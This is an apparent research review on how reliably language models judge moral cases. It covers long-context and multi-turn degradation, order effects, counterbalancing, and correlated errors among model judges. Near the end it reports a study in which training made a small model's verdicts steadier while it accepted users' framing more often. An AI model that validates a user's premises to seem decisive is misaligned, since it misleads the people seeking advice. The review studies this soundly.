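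By 2025, most models did well on the standard *needle-in-a-haystack* test, in which a researcher hides one odd sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, argued that the test understates what real work requires, because the hidden sentence usually shares words with the question and the text contains no similar sentences to confuse with it. A harder test called NoLiMa removes the shared words. Someone reading a case file might likewise need to see that "the sponsor's daughter runs the laboratory" answers a question about conflicts of interest.

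*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) builds on NoLiMa with texts of up to a million characters and requires models to cite the lines that support their answers. In one version, the text contains a second sentence that contradicts common knowledge, and the model has to follow the text. Readers of philosophers' cases have to do the same. In Push, for example, they must accept that a hiker with a heavy backpack can stop a boxcar, whatever they believe about boxcars.

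Another test, MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution), measures how well a model tells similar items apart. The model is given a long conversation containing several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about the sea, and must reproduce the reply to a particular one, say the third. The table gives scores out of 100 on the eight-request version.

| Model | Released | Shorter text | About a million tokens |
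|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 77 (128,000 tokens) | 26.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 91.9 (256,000) | 78.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2026 | 59.2 (256,000) | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 91.5 (256,000–512,000) | 73.8 (512,000–1 million) |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 100 (256,000–512,000) | 96.3 (512,000–1 million) |

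The last two rows come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The Opus figures come from AllThings.How's summary of Anthropic's system card, though The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window* lists Opus 4.6 at 76. The Sonnet 4.5 figure comes from the same Decoder article. R&D World took the Gemini scores from Google's evaluation card. All of these figures were reported by the models' developers, and this version of the test is OpenAI's own.

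Even so, the best score at the longest length in the table rose from under 30 to over 96 in one year. Opus 4.7, however, was better than Opus 4.6 at programming but much worse on this test, so a committee that upgrades its model cannot assume that the new one reads long files as well as the old one did. A model that is good at finding a single needle can still do poorly on MRCR. A comparison on the vendor blog CodingFleet, which should be treated with some care, gives Opus 4.7 89% on a single needle at a million tokens, against 32.2% on MRCR.

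Noticing what is absent is harder still. AbsenceBench, which the programmer Simon Willison described in 2025, gives a model a text and a copy with parts removed, and asks what is missing. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best average in his table, 71.2 out of 100, but it scored 95.4 on sequences and 30.9 on proposed changes to software. One likely reason for the difficulty is that a gap contains no token for the model to attend to. The models in his table are old by now, and GPT-6 Astra might do much better. But an ethics committee often needs to notice what an application leaves out, such as a risk that the protocol mentions and the consent form does not, and a good MRCR score is not evidence that a model can do this.

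Perfect retrieval also does not imply perfect use of a document. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model has to choose the right figures from real spreadsheets and reports. By OpenAI's account, Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got 62.5% of the questions right on all five of its attempts. Document length may have had little to do with its failures on the rest.

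### Instructions spread over several messages

In conversations, models' performance drops at much shorter lengths. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 instructions from existing tests of programming, arithmetic, summarising and similar tasks into pieces. In one example, the first message asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages say that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece at a time.

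The researchers tested 15 models, ten times per instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, performance was 39% lower when the model got the instruction in pieces, one message at a time, than when it got the original instruction whole. Models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance, so splitting the instruction does not explain the drop. In a smaller experiment with two models, the loss appeared with only two messages, so a full context window cannot be the cause.

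Laban and colleagues then separated two kinds of loss. They defined a model's *aptitude* on an instruction as its 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, roughly its score when it does well, and its *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Spreading out the instruction lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. For the same model and instruction, the best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average.

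The main cause seems to be that models answer too early. A model told that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60 will say three hours. Once it learns that some of them melt, the right answer is five, but its first answer is already part of the conversation, and models relied too heavily on their own earlier attempts. They also wrote long replies that mixed their assumptions with the user's facts, and gave too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. Reasoning models had about as much trouble as the others.

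Setting the temperature to zero cut GPT-4o's unreliability on whole instructions from 17.8 points to 2.8, but left it at around 30 when the pieces came one by one, probably because a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. Restating the facts helped more. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1 when the pieces came one by one, 76.6 when a final message repeated all of them, and 90.9 when the same list of pieces was the whole conversation. In the last two cases, the model had everything it needed in one message, so the 14-point gap between them must be due to the earlier exchange that was still in its context window.

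These models are from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones have the same weakness in a milder form. Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average loss fell from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Performance improved most in Python programming, where some models lost only 10 to 20%.

A second retest, *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested five models on 627 instructions split up in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and 0.193 to 0.224 for three older or smaller models. Grok had the highest score on whole instructions but not the smallest loss, so a strong result on single questions does not show how well a model handles a conversation.

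Li and colleagues also tested how much of the loss comes from the model's own words. They replayed finished conversations with the user's messages unchanged, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. Scores rose slightly on average, from 0.550 to 0.577. To check whether the model improved only because it had less to read, they repeated "Acknowledged" until each reply was as long as the original. In the 264 conversations where they compared the two methods, the gain was 0.069 with the short replacement and 0.068 with the long one, so it came from removing what the model had said rather than from shortening the text.

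The effect varied widely around this average. Erasing the replies helped a great deal on tasks that involved calling software functions but hurt on coding tasks, presumably because the earlier replies contained drafts worth keeping. It also made DeepSeek V3.2 clearly worse. On tasks with a right answer, 51% of the conversations that had failed now succeeded, and 15% of those that had succeeded now failed.

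Some of those reversals are probably noise. A conversation that failed once might succeed when rerun unchanged, because the models were not fully repeatable even at a temperature of zero. When Li and colleagues picked 60 of their most effective single edits and ran each three times, only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Noise matters less for the comparison between short and long replacements, since it should affect both about equally.

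Researchers disagree about why conversation causes this loss. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, think that the models misjudge what the user wants rather than lose any ability. They report that a method aimed at this gap recovers much of the loss. Their explanation fits the early answers, because a model that takes the first message for a complete request will try to fulfil it. In systems that look up documents before answering, *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) finds that part of the loss comes from rewording the question and part from spreading it over several messages, and that some of the loss can be recovered.

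The setting closest to moral advice is medical advice. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) scored models on real patients' questions and follow-ups. GPT-5 scored 75.2 on the first question, 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third, and Claude Haiku fell from 72.3 to 47.3. Both then roughly levelled off. These drops are harder to interpret than Laban's because the later questions were different and may have been more difficult. But a patient who judged Haiku by its first answer would have trusted the next ones too much.

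### Long case files, many cases and early rules

None of the moral experiments described so far used a long text. The conversations in the study by Tennant and colleagues had only two to five exchanges, yet splitting the arguments over two messages changed 10 to 24% of the models' recommendations. The effect of hundreds of pages on moral verdicts has to be inferred from tests with other material, and the inference is stronger for some uses than for others.

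In a long case file, the best current models will probably find a decisive fact that is stated plainly, whichever page it is on. But a verdict may depend on many facts at once, and then a small chance of missing each one can become a large chance of judging without all of them. If a verdict depends on ten facts and a model notices each with a probability of 96%, independently of the rest, it will have all ten only about two thirds of the time. At 74% per fact, it will have all ten about 5% of the time. The per-fact rates are close to the MRCR scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in the last column of the table. The calculation is crude, because an MRCR score is not a probability of noticing a fact, and a model that misses one fact may be more likely to miss others.

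A model's ability to retrieve text from a long file is weaker evidence that it will notice a moral problem when the file never states the problem outright. A model might retrieve both the consent form and the protocol word for word and still not see that together they mislead the volunteers. Human committee members miss such problems too, and finding out whether they miss more than models do would require giving both the same files.

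The second use is judging many cases in one conversation, as an ethicist seeking reflective equilibrium would want. By the thirtieth case, the model has 29 earlier cases and its 29 verdicts in context. Similar cases compete for attention, so the model may mix up their details, much as it confuses the third poem with the fifth. Its earlier verdicts also influence it separately, and the experiments with "Acknowledged" suggest that their content matters more than their length. A consistent judge should consult her earlier verdicts, but Laban's conversations raise the worry that a hasty verdict on the first case could carry as much authority as a careful one.

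An early verdict can cause the same trouble within a single case. Someone might ask a chatbot whether to report a colleague who takes supplies home from work, and mention only in later messages that the colleague gives them to a shelter and that the manager knows. If the model condemned the colleague in its first reply, that reply is still in its context when it processes the new facts. People who had to rate Switch before they saw Push were in a similar position if they could not go back. Unlike a person's first impression, though, a model's first reply can be deleted.

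The third use is stating principles early and applying them late. A hospital might open a session with five rules for allocating beds and then submit a hundred patients' cases. Neither long-document tests nor conversation tests show whether the model still applies the rules in the hundredth verdict. Laban and colleagues observed that models overweight the first and last messages, which would favour rules stated at the very start, but the preference for recent text in *HELMET* would work against them. Repeating the rules with every patient is the obvious precaution. When Laban's simulated user repeated all the earlier facts in each new message, GPT-4o's score rose only modestly, from 59.1 to 65.3.

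A researcher could test how length affects a model's use of a rule by stating the rule, adding 0, 10,000 or 500,000 tokens of unrelated applications, and then presenting a case that the rule decides. Running each version several times would show how often verdicts vary even when the text stays the same. Repeating the test with filler made up of similar cases under slightly different rules would separate the effect of length from the effect of competing rules.

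### Comparison with fatigue

Fatigue in people means that performance declines with hours worked and recovers with rest, though the evidence that it changes their verdicts is mixed. A model's decline in performance depends on the text in its context when it makes a judgment, so a long file can cause it trouble even as the first task of the day, when a human reader is freshest.

Long-context degradation is therefore closer to the ordinary limit on human attention than to tiredness. The attention formula has the same form as the rational-inattention formula for human choice. Andersson and colleagues represented fatigue in that formula as a rise in λ, the cost of information. In the toy model, nothing like λ rises with use, and the relevant token loses weight only because the same total weight is divided among more tokens.

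A fresh session removes the part of the loss that comes from earlier text. GPT-4o scored 14 points higher when it received the same list in a new session than when the list was recapped in the original conversation. A human judge, by contrast, still remembers the morning's cases after a break.

Starting a new session also discards useful context, so for long-running work developers use *compaction*, in which the model replaces the earlier conversation with a summary when the context window fills up. OpenAI acknowledges that each compaction can leave out details, and now lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier context windows instead. The damage from compaction varies by model. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested how well models used evidence from earlier in a conversation, before and after compaction. GPT-5 used the right evidence on 76 of 100 questions in all the states compared, whereas the open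 models lost between 43% and 100% of their performance.

Laban's team recommends that ordinary users do something similar by hand. When a conversation goes wrong, the user should ask the model to summarise all the requests so far, then paste the summary into a new chat. For a moral question, the summary needs checking because it comes from the same crowded conversation. A model that has already condemned the colleague may leave out the shelter.

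## What repetition, reordering and averaging can remove

The removal view is strongest for a procedure that asks a model about each case many times, in different orders and wordings, and averages the verdicts. How much error this removes depends on how the procedure varies the question and how much the answers' errors overlap.

### Counterbalancing

*Counterbalancing* means presenting every order or wording equally often so that their effects cancel in the average. Two options need only two runs, one in each order. Ten cases in one conversation have 3,628,800 possible orders (10 × 9 × … × 1), which is too many to run.

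A design called a *balanced Latin square* needs only ten of them. Number the cases from 1 to 10 and start with this sequence:

1, 2, 10, 3, 9, 4, 8, 5, 7, 6

Adding 1 to every number, with 10 becoming 1, gives the next sequence, and this continues until there are ten sequences. Each case then appears once in every position and once directly after every other case. Sequences six to ten are sequences one to five in turn, each read backwards, so Push comes before Switch in exactly five of the ten.

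The ten sequences cancel the effects of a case's position and of the case just before it, if these effects simply add up. They do not cancel an effect that depends on a particular combination of earlier cases, such as a harsher verdict on Switch only when both Push and the surgeon came earlier.

Researchers may not need to balance the order of options exactly. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, studied models that grade a text by choosing from a list of five described scores. Some models favored the score at the top of the list and others the one at the bottom, so no single correction would work for all of them. Ten random orders did about as well as ten rotations that put every score in every position twice. Among the models that benefited, the first three orders produced about two thirds of the gain, and the first five produced 85%.

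Comparing cases in pairs takes far more runs. A thousand cases form 499,500 pairs, so judging each pair in both orders takes 999,000 runs. A sorting program could rank the cases with roughly 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 if each pair is judged in both orders, by skipping any pair whose result follows from earlier ones. But this works only if the verdicts are transitive, and in the study of seven kinds of wrongdoing, 24 of the 60 sets of verdicts failed even the easiest test of transitivity.

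### What balancing loses

When a judge picks a different option after the order changes, the usual remedy is to score the pair as a tie. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open families compare pairs of AI-written replies in both orders, and 55.4% of the pairs reversed. A judge that chose at random would reverse only half of the pairs, so noise alone cannot explain this rate. Scoring the reversals as ties cancelled the bias toward a position but also discarded any real preference the judge had on those pairs. It did not remove the judges' bias toward their own family, as each family's replies still received 3 to 8 points more support from the judge of the same family than from the other judges.

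A researcher who can read the model's probabilities, and not just its verdicts, loses less information. Suppose a model without position bias would call a theft worse than a lie 55% of the time, and a strong bias adds 3 to the log-odds of whichever option comes first. The model then calls the theft worse 96% of the time when the theft comes first and 6% of the time when it comes second. If the researcher collects one verdict in each order, the two nearly always split between the theft and the lie. Averaging the two probabilities gives 50.9%, which shrinks the model's five-point lean toward the theft to less than one point. Averaging the log-odds instead recovers the 55%.

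Balancing also assumes that the two orders distort judgments equally and in opposite directions. This is reasonable for two printed options, since one has to come first, but less reasonable for cases. In the 2015 study of philosophers and other academics, Switch had an average badness rating of 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, so a balanced average gives 3.7. If reading another case first distorts the verdict, the right figure is 3.2, and the balanced average keeps half of the distortion. If people learn something from the earlier case, as the reasons view allows, the right figure may be 4.2. With a model, a researcher can measure the two ratings separately, using fresh sessions for the first and sessions where Switch follows another case for the second.

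### Repeating the question unchanged

Repeating an identical question removes only noise, and it can make a judge look better than it is. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a model scored 20 responses twice and gave the same scores both times. The reliability coefficient was 1, as it would be for any judge that repeats its scores, however bad they are. In *MEDit-Bench* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro chose between videos edited by people and by AI. Its repeated runs agreed 83 to 87% of the time when the order stayed the same, but reversing the order greatly changed the results.

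*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) found a similar result in a test closer to ethics, in which models sorted statements about values. Fewer than ten runs gave a fairly stable estimate of how a model's values fit together. But paraphrasing the prompt greatly changed GPT-5.1's average ordering of the statements. The correlation between the old and new orderings was 0.10 at temperature zero and 0.30 at temperature 0.7, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

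Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers depend more on wording. Suppose a model says "permissible" 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero, it always says "permissible" under the first and never under the second, so removing the randomness widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100.

Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measured this in models that choose the better of two answers. They gave Qwen3.6-27B 40 questions in 48 wordings and both answer orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to zero reduced disagreement between identical calls from 35% to less than 1%, but the part of the disagreement that came from wording rose from about 1 percentage point to 5. It also produced more ties in votes balanced across the two orders. The estimated effect on accuracy changed by almost 10 points depending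 on whether the researchers counted ties as abstentions or broke them with a coin toss.

A procedure that repeats questions should vary their wording, their order and the form of the answer. Averaging over "approve" and "oppose" questions cancels a bias toward the word "yes" or "no". But a bias toward affirming a verdict can stay hidden in such questions, so free-text answers are a useful check.

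### The variance of an average

Suppose that *n* verdicts, expressed as numbers, each have variance *s*², and that the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The variance of their sum is *ns*² for the verdicts themselves plus *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*² for the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives

variance of the average = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*]

Only the second term in the brackets shrinks as *n* grows. The table shows how much of a single verdict's variance remains after averaging.

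| Verdicts averaged | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% | 80% |
| 10 | 10% | 37% | 73% |
| 100 | 1% | 31% | 70% |

If the correlation between runs is *r* = 0.3, averaging a hundred runs still leaves about 31% of the variance of one run, and averaging a million would leave 30%. The *effective number of votes*, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*), expresses the same limit as the number of independent verdicts that would give an equally precise average. It can never exceed 1/*r*, so at *r* = 0.3 an average of correlated verdicts is never more precise than an average of about 3.3 independent ones.

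Runs of one model on a single case with a single prompt are independent random draws. Across many cases, though, their verdicts correlate, because a model that errs on a case in one run will probably err on it in the next. Repetition brings the average closer to the model's typical verdict under that prompt, whether or not the verdict is sound.

The formula leaves out any error that pushes every run in the same direction on every case. If each run rates lying one point too harshly, so does the average of a million runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the two kinds of error. Variation from the choice of items, the wording and the repeated run shrinks as a researcher collects more of each, but the influence of the model, the temperature and the scoring method shrinks only if she varies those too. In *CyclicJudge*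 (2026), where five models graded other models' replies, constant differences in severity between the judge models made up more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores in the standard setup.

### Correlated errors within one model

Researchers have measured these correlations mostly on tasks with an answer key. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, sampled the same model several times and took a majority vote on which of two replies was better. The correlation between the errors of different runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. Even many runs are therefore equivalent to only about one independent vote for Qwen3 and one and a half for MiniMax. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

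Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times for each problem and prompt. About 80% of the problems had the same result on all five runs. The correlation between runs ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. The researchers calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the margin of error on a model's score by 14% for the typical model and by at most 23% for any model. The formula also gives 23% for the lowest correlation, because the margin of error is proportional to the square root of the variance, and the square root of 0.59 is 0.77.

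Both studies used low to moderate temperatures, and repetition has little to average out when a model either can or cannot solve a problem. Ambiguous moral cases, on which a model's answers split more evenly, should give lower correlations and more room for improvement. But the lower correlations would come from extra noise, and averaging out that noise would still leave the model's stable leanings.

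### Correlated errors across models

Polling several models can add little accuracy over using the best one, even if it avoids the leanings that a single model's runs share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It counted an answer as an error if it differed from the label most of 100 people had chosen for that item. The models' combined vote matched the majority label 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges of the same individual quality would have reached about 94%.

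All nine models got the same 51 of 1,000 items wrong, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. Rewording the prompt, reversing the labels and changing the temperature barely changed the number of effective votes. Asking the models to reason first lowered it from 2.2 to 1.9.

Three more studies had similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two replies. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product descriptions for online shops. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models together reproduce the spread of human opinion about as well as two to four randomly chosen people. The table gives the figures from the studies that report an average correlation between errors.

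| Judges | Correlation | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models from seven families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt (*SynthAVE*) | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Five small open models, two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three models in the last row come from different companies and are each right 91 to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. They are more accurate than the small open models but less independent of one another. Mixing strong and weak models raised the effective number of votes to 3.8, but the weak models' lower accuracy outweighed the added independence. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

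A panel can still outperform each of its members, as the one in *SynthAVE* did. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together were right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the vote often produced a shared wrong answer.

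Moral verdicts have no agreed answer key, so researchers can measure agreement but cannot measure correlated error in this way. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), frontier models gave the same moral label to a scenario 91% of the time, compared with 88% for human annotators. Some of this agreement may come from getting easy cases right. But if ten models that learned from similar text all condemn an act, their unanimity is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models. In Kohli's study, unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if errors were independent.

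### Steadier verdicts that were not better

Developers could also try to train the inconsistency away. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported one attempt in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They started with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model, and extracted 156 dilemmas from four classic novels. A logic program checked that no action could fulfil both conflicting duties in each dilemma as they had encoded it.

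The model argued each dilemma from five ethical standpoints, such as Kantian ethics or utilitarianism, and wrote eight answers for each standpoint. It then judged its own answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. A preference that reversed with the order counted as a tie. Training rewarded the answers that won. The researchers expected that a model that argued better would also judge better.

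Afterwards, they tested the model on material it had not trained on. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous scenarios that flipped when the options changed places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to advice posts | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
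| Replies that sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choice of a fable's moral from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Flips fell by more than half, and the advice became much more direct. But the model accepted the user's framing more often, took the narrator's side about as often as before, and did slightly worse on the fables. The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will base them on the most readily available premises, which are usually the user's. If a user asks how to punish a friend's betrayal, for example, the model may accept that it was a betrayal.

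The steadiness did not extend to judging which of two human-written arguments was better. On that task, the same trained model's preference reversed with the order of the arguments 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

The researchers also tried a simpler method, putting four chosen examples in the untrained model's prompt, which produced a more extreme version of the same tradeoff. Flips fell to 2.1%. The model sided with the narrator less often (26.8%) but accepted the user's framing more often (29.0%). It also called 32 of 587 clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, compared with 5 without the examples.

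The study covers only one small model, and the researchers trained each version only once. The model scored its own replies for hedging and framing, although a larger model from the same family confirmed the direction of both changes. Choosing the moral of a fable tests reading as well as moral judgment. The model also sampled its answers, so part of the drop in flips may reflect less random variation, since a more decisive model also agrees with itself more often when the same question is repeated unchanged. Still, the researchers trained two other versions, one on dilemmas that did not come from novels and one in which training also shaped the model's reasoning before its answer. Both also flipped less often without judging any better.

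This experiment used training, but its lesson also applies to averaging. Averaging the two orders reduces flips by construction, however good or bad the verdicts are. When Xu and colleagues removed position bias by reordering, scores moved reliably closer to human ratings mainly for models that started with a strong bias.

### Fresh sessions and comparing cases

Judging each case in a fresh session is the cleanest way to remove order effects between cases, but it is a poor way to seek reflective equilibrium because the model can't compare the cases. Thomson rejected Foot's principle because she compared the driver, the surgeon and the passer-by. A model that judged each of them in a separate session could give three sensible verdicts and have no chance to notice the problem. If all the cases share a session, their order can influence the verdicts again, and with enough cases the long context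 also degrades the model's performance.

One compromise is to compare cases two at a time, in both orders, and combine the verdicts with an ordinary program, which has no position bias. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* traces formal versions of reflective equilibrium to a 2021 model by Beisbart that combines logic with optimisation. Such a program can detect a cycle in which the first wrong is worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first. It cannot determine which of the three verdicts to give up without a weight for each, and choosing those weights is a moral judgment that requires considering all three cases together.

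Another compromise is to put every case in one session, repeat the session in a balanced set of orders, and combine the results. Ratings are easy to average, but principles are not.

| Session | Is it always wrong to use a person as a means? | Does turning the trolley onto the loop use a person? | Is turning it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
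| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each session's answers are consistent, but the majority answers contradict one another: using a person is always wrong, turning the trolley uses a person, and turning it is not wrong. Committees of people have the same problem, known as the *discursive dilemma*. A researcher can avoid it by choosing the single session that agrees best with the others instead of taking a vote on each question. She then gets a coherent view, but its details may depend on the order of the cases in that session.

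A third possibility is to do the comparing during training. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* likens pretraining text to a person's initial judgments, the human feedback in post-training to considered judgments, and repeated criticism and revision to the search for equilibrium. If the analogy holds, every new session starts from verdicts that training has already adjusted to one another. But users cannot inspect that adjustment or repeat it in a different order, and the DeepMind experiment shows that training can reward the appearance of a settled view.

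The most practical arrangement probably has two stages. A researcher first collects verdicts in fresh sessions, with balanced wordings and option orders, and notes where they conflict with one another or with a principle. She then gives the model only the conflicting cases, in several orders, and asks which verdict or principle it would revise. If the model makes the same revision in every order, then at least the order did not cause it. If it makes the revision only when Push comes first, it has no settled view. This procedure reduces the effects of order and length but does not eliminate them, and the second stage can still reproduce any leaning from the first.

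### A counterbalanced panel of philosophers

Philosophers can use most of these methods too. If half of a panel reads Switch first and half reads Push first, the order effect cancels in the average about as well as it does for a model. Here too, though, the errors may not be equal and opposite. For example, balancing the "saved" and "die" wordings of the disaster scenarios would put philosophers' preference for the gamble at about 56%, midway between 32% and 79%, but the figure might be different if neither wording misled them.

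A first verdict, unaffected by earlier cases, is harder to get from people than from a language model because each person can give only one. A design that uses only first verdicts on ten cases therefore needs ten times as many people as one that uses all their answers. Pairwise comparison is even harder to do with people. At a minute each, 999,000 comparisons would take 16,650 hours. Divided among the 497 philosophers in the 2015 study, that is more than 33 hours each, long enough that fatigue is a plausible worry. A developer can run the same comparisons on a model in parallel and repeat them with the next model.

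The philosophers' errors appear to be more independent than the models' errors, though the evidence is indirect. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators provide 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for his nine models. By the formula, the correlation between people's errors is about 0.08 to 0.16, so an unlimited number of annotators would be equivalent to between 6 and 12 independent ones, while an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to about three.

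The comparison favors people in two ways. The answer key was the majority opinion of human annotators, so mistakes shared by most models counted as mistakes but those shared by most people did not. The annotators were also not philosophers. Philosophers have read many of the same papers and argued over the same cases, so their errors on the trolley problem may be more alike than those of strangers.

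Philosophers on a panel also disagree in ways that averaging should not remove. When a Kantian and a utilitarian rate Push differently, the gap comes from their different moral theories rather than from noise around a shared true value, and the midpoint is a view that neither holds. Panel members can explain their disagreement to one another and sometimes change their minds, although discussion makes their later verdicts less independent.

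With a correlation of 0.3 between model runs, averaging the first ten removes 63% of the variance of a single run, and adding the next ninety removes only another 6%. An ethics committee that already has ten balanced runs would therefore gain little from ninety more. It could learn more from one philosopher who reads the case before seeing the model's verdict.
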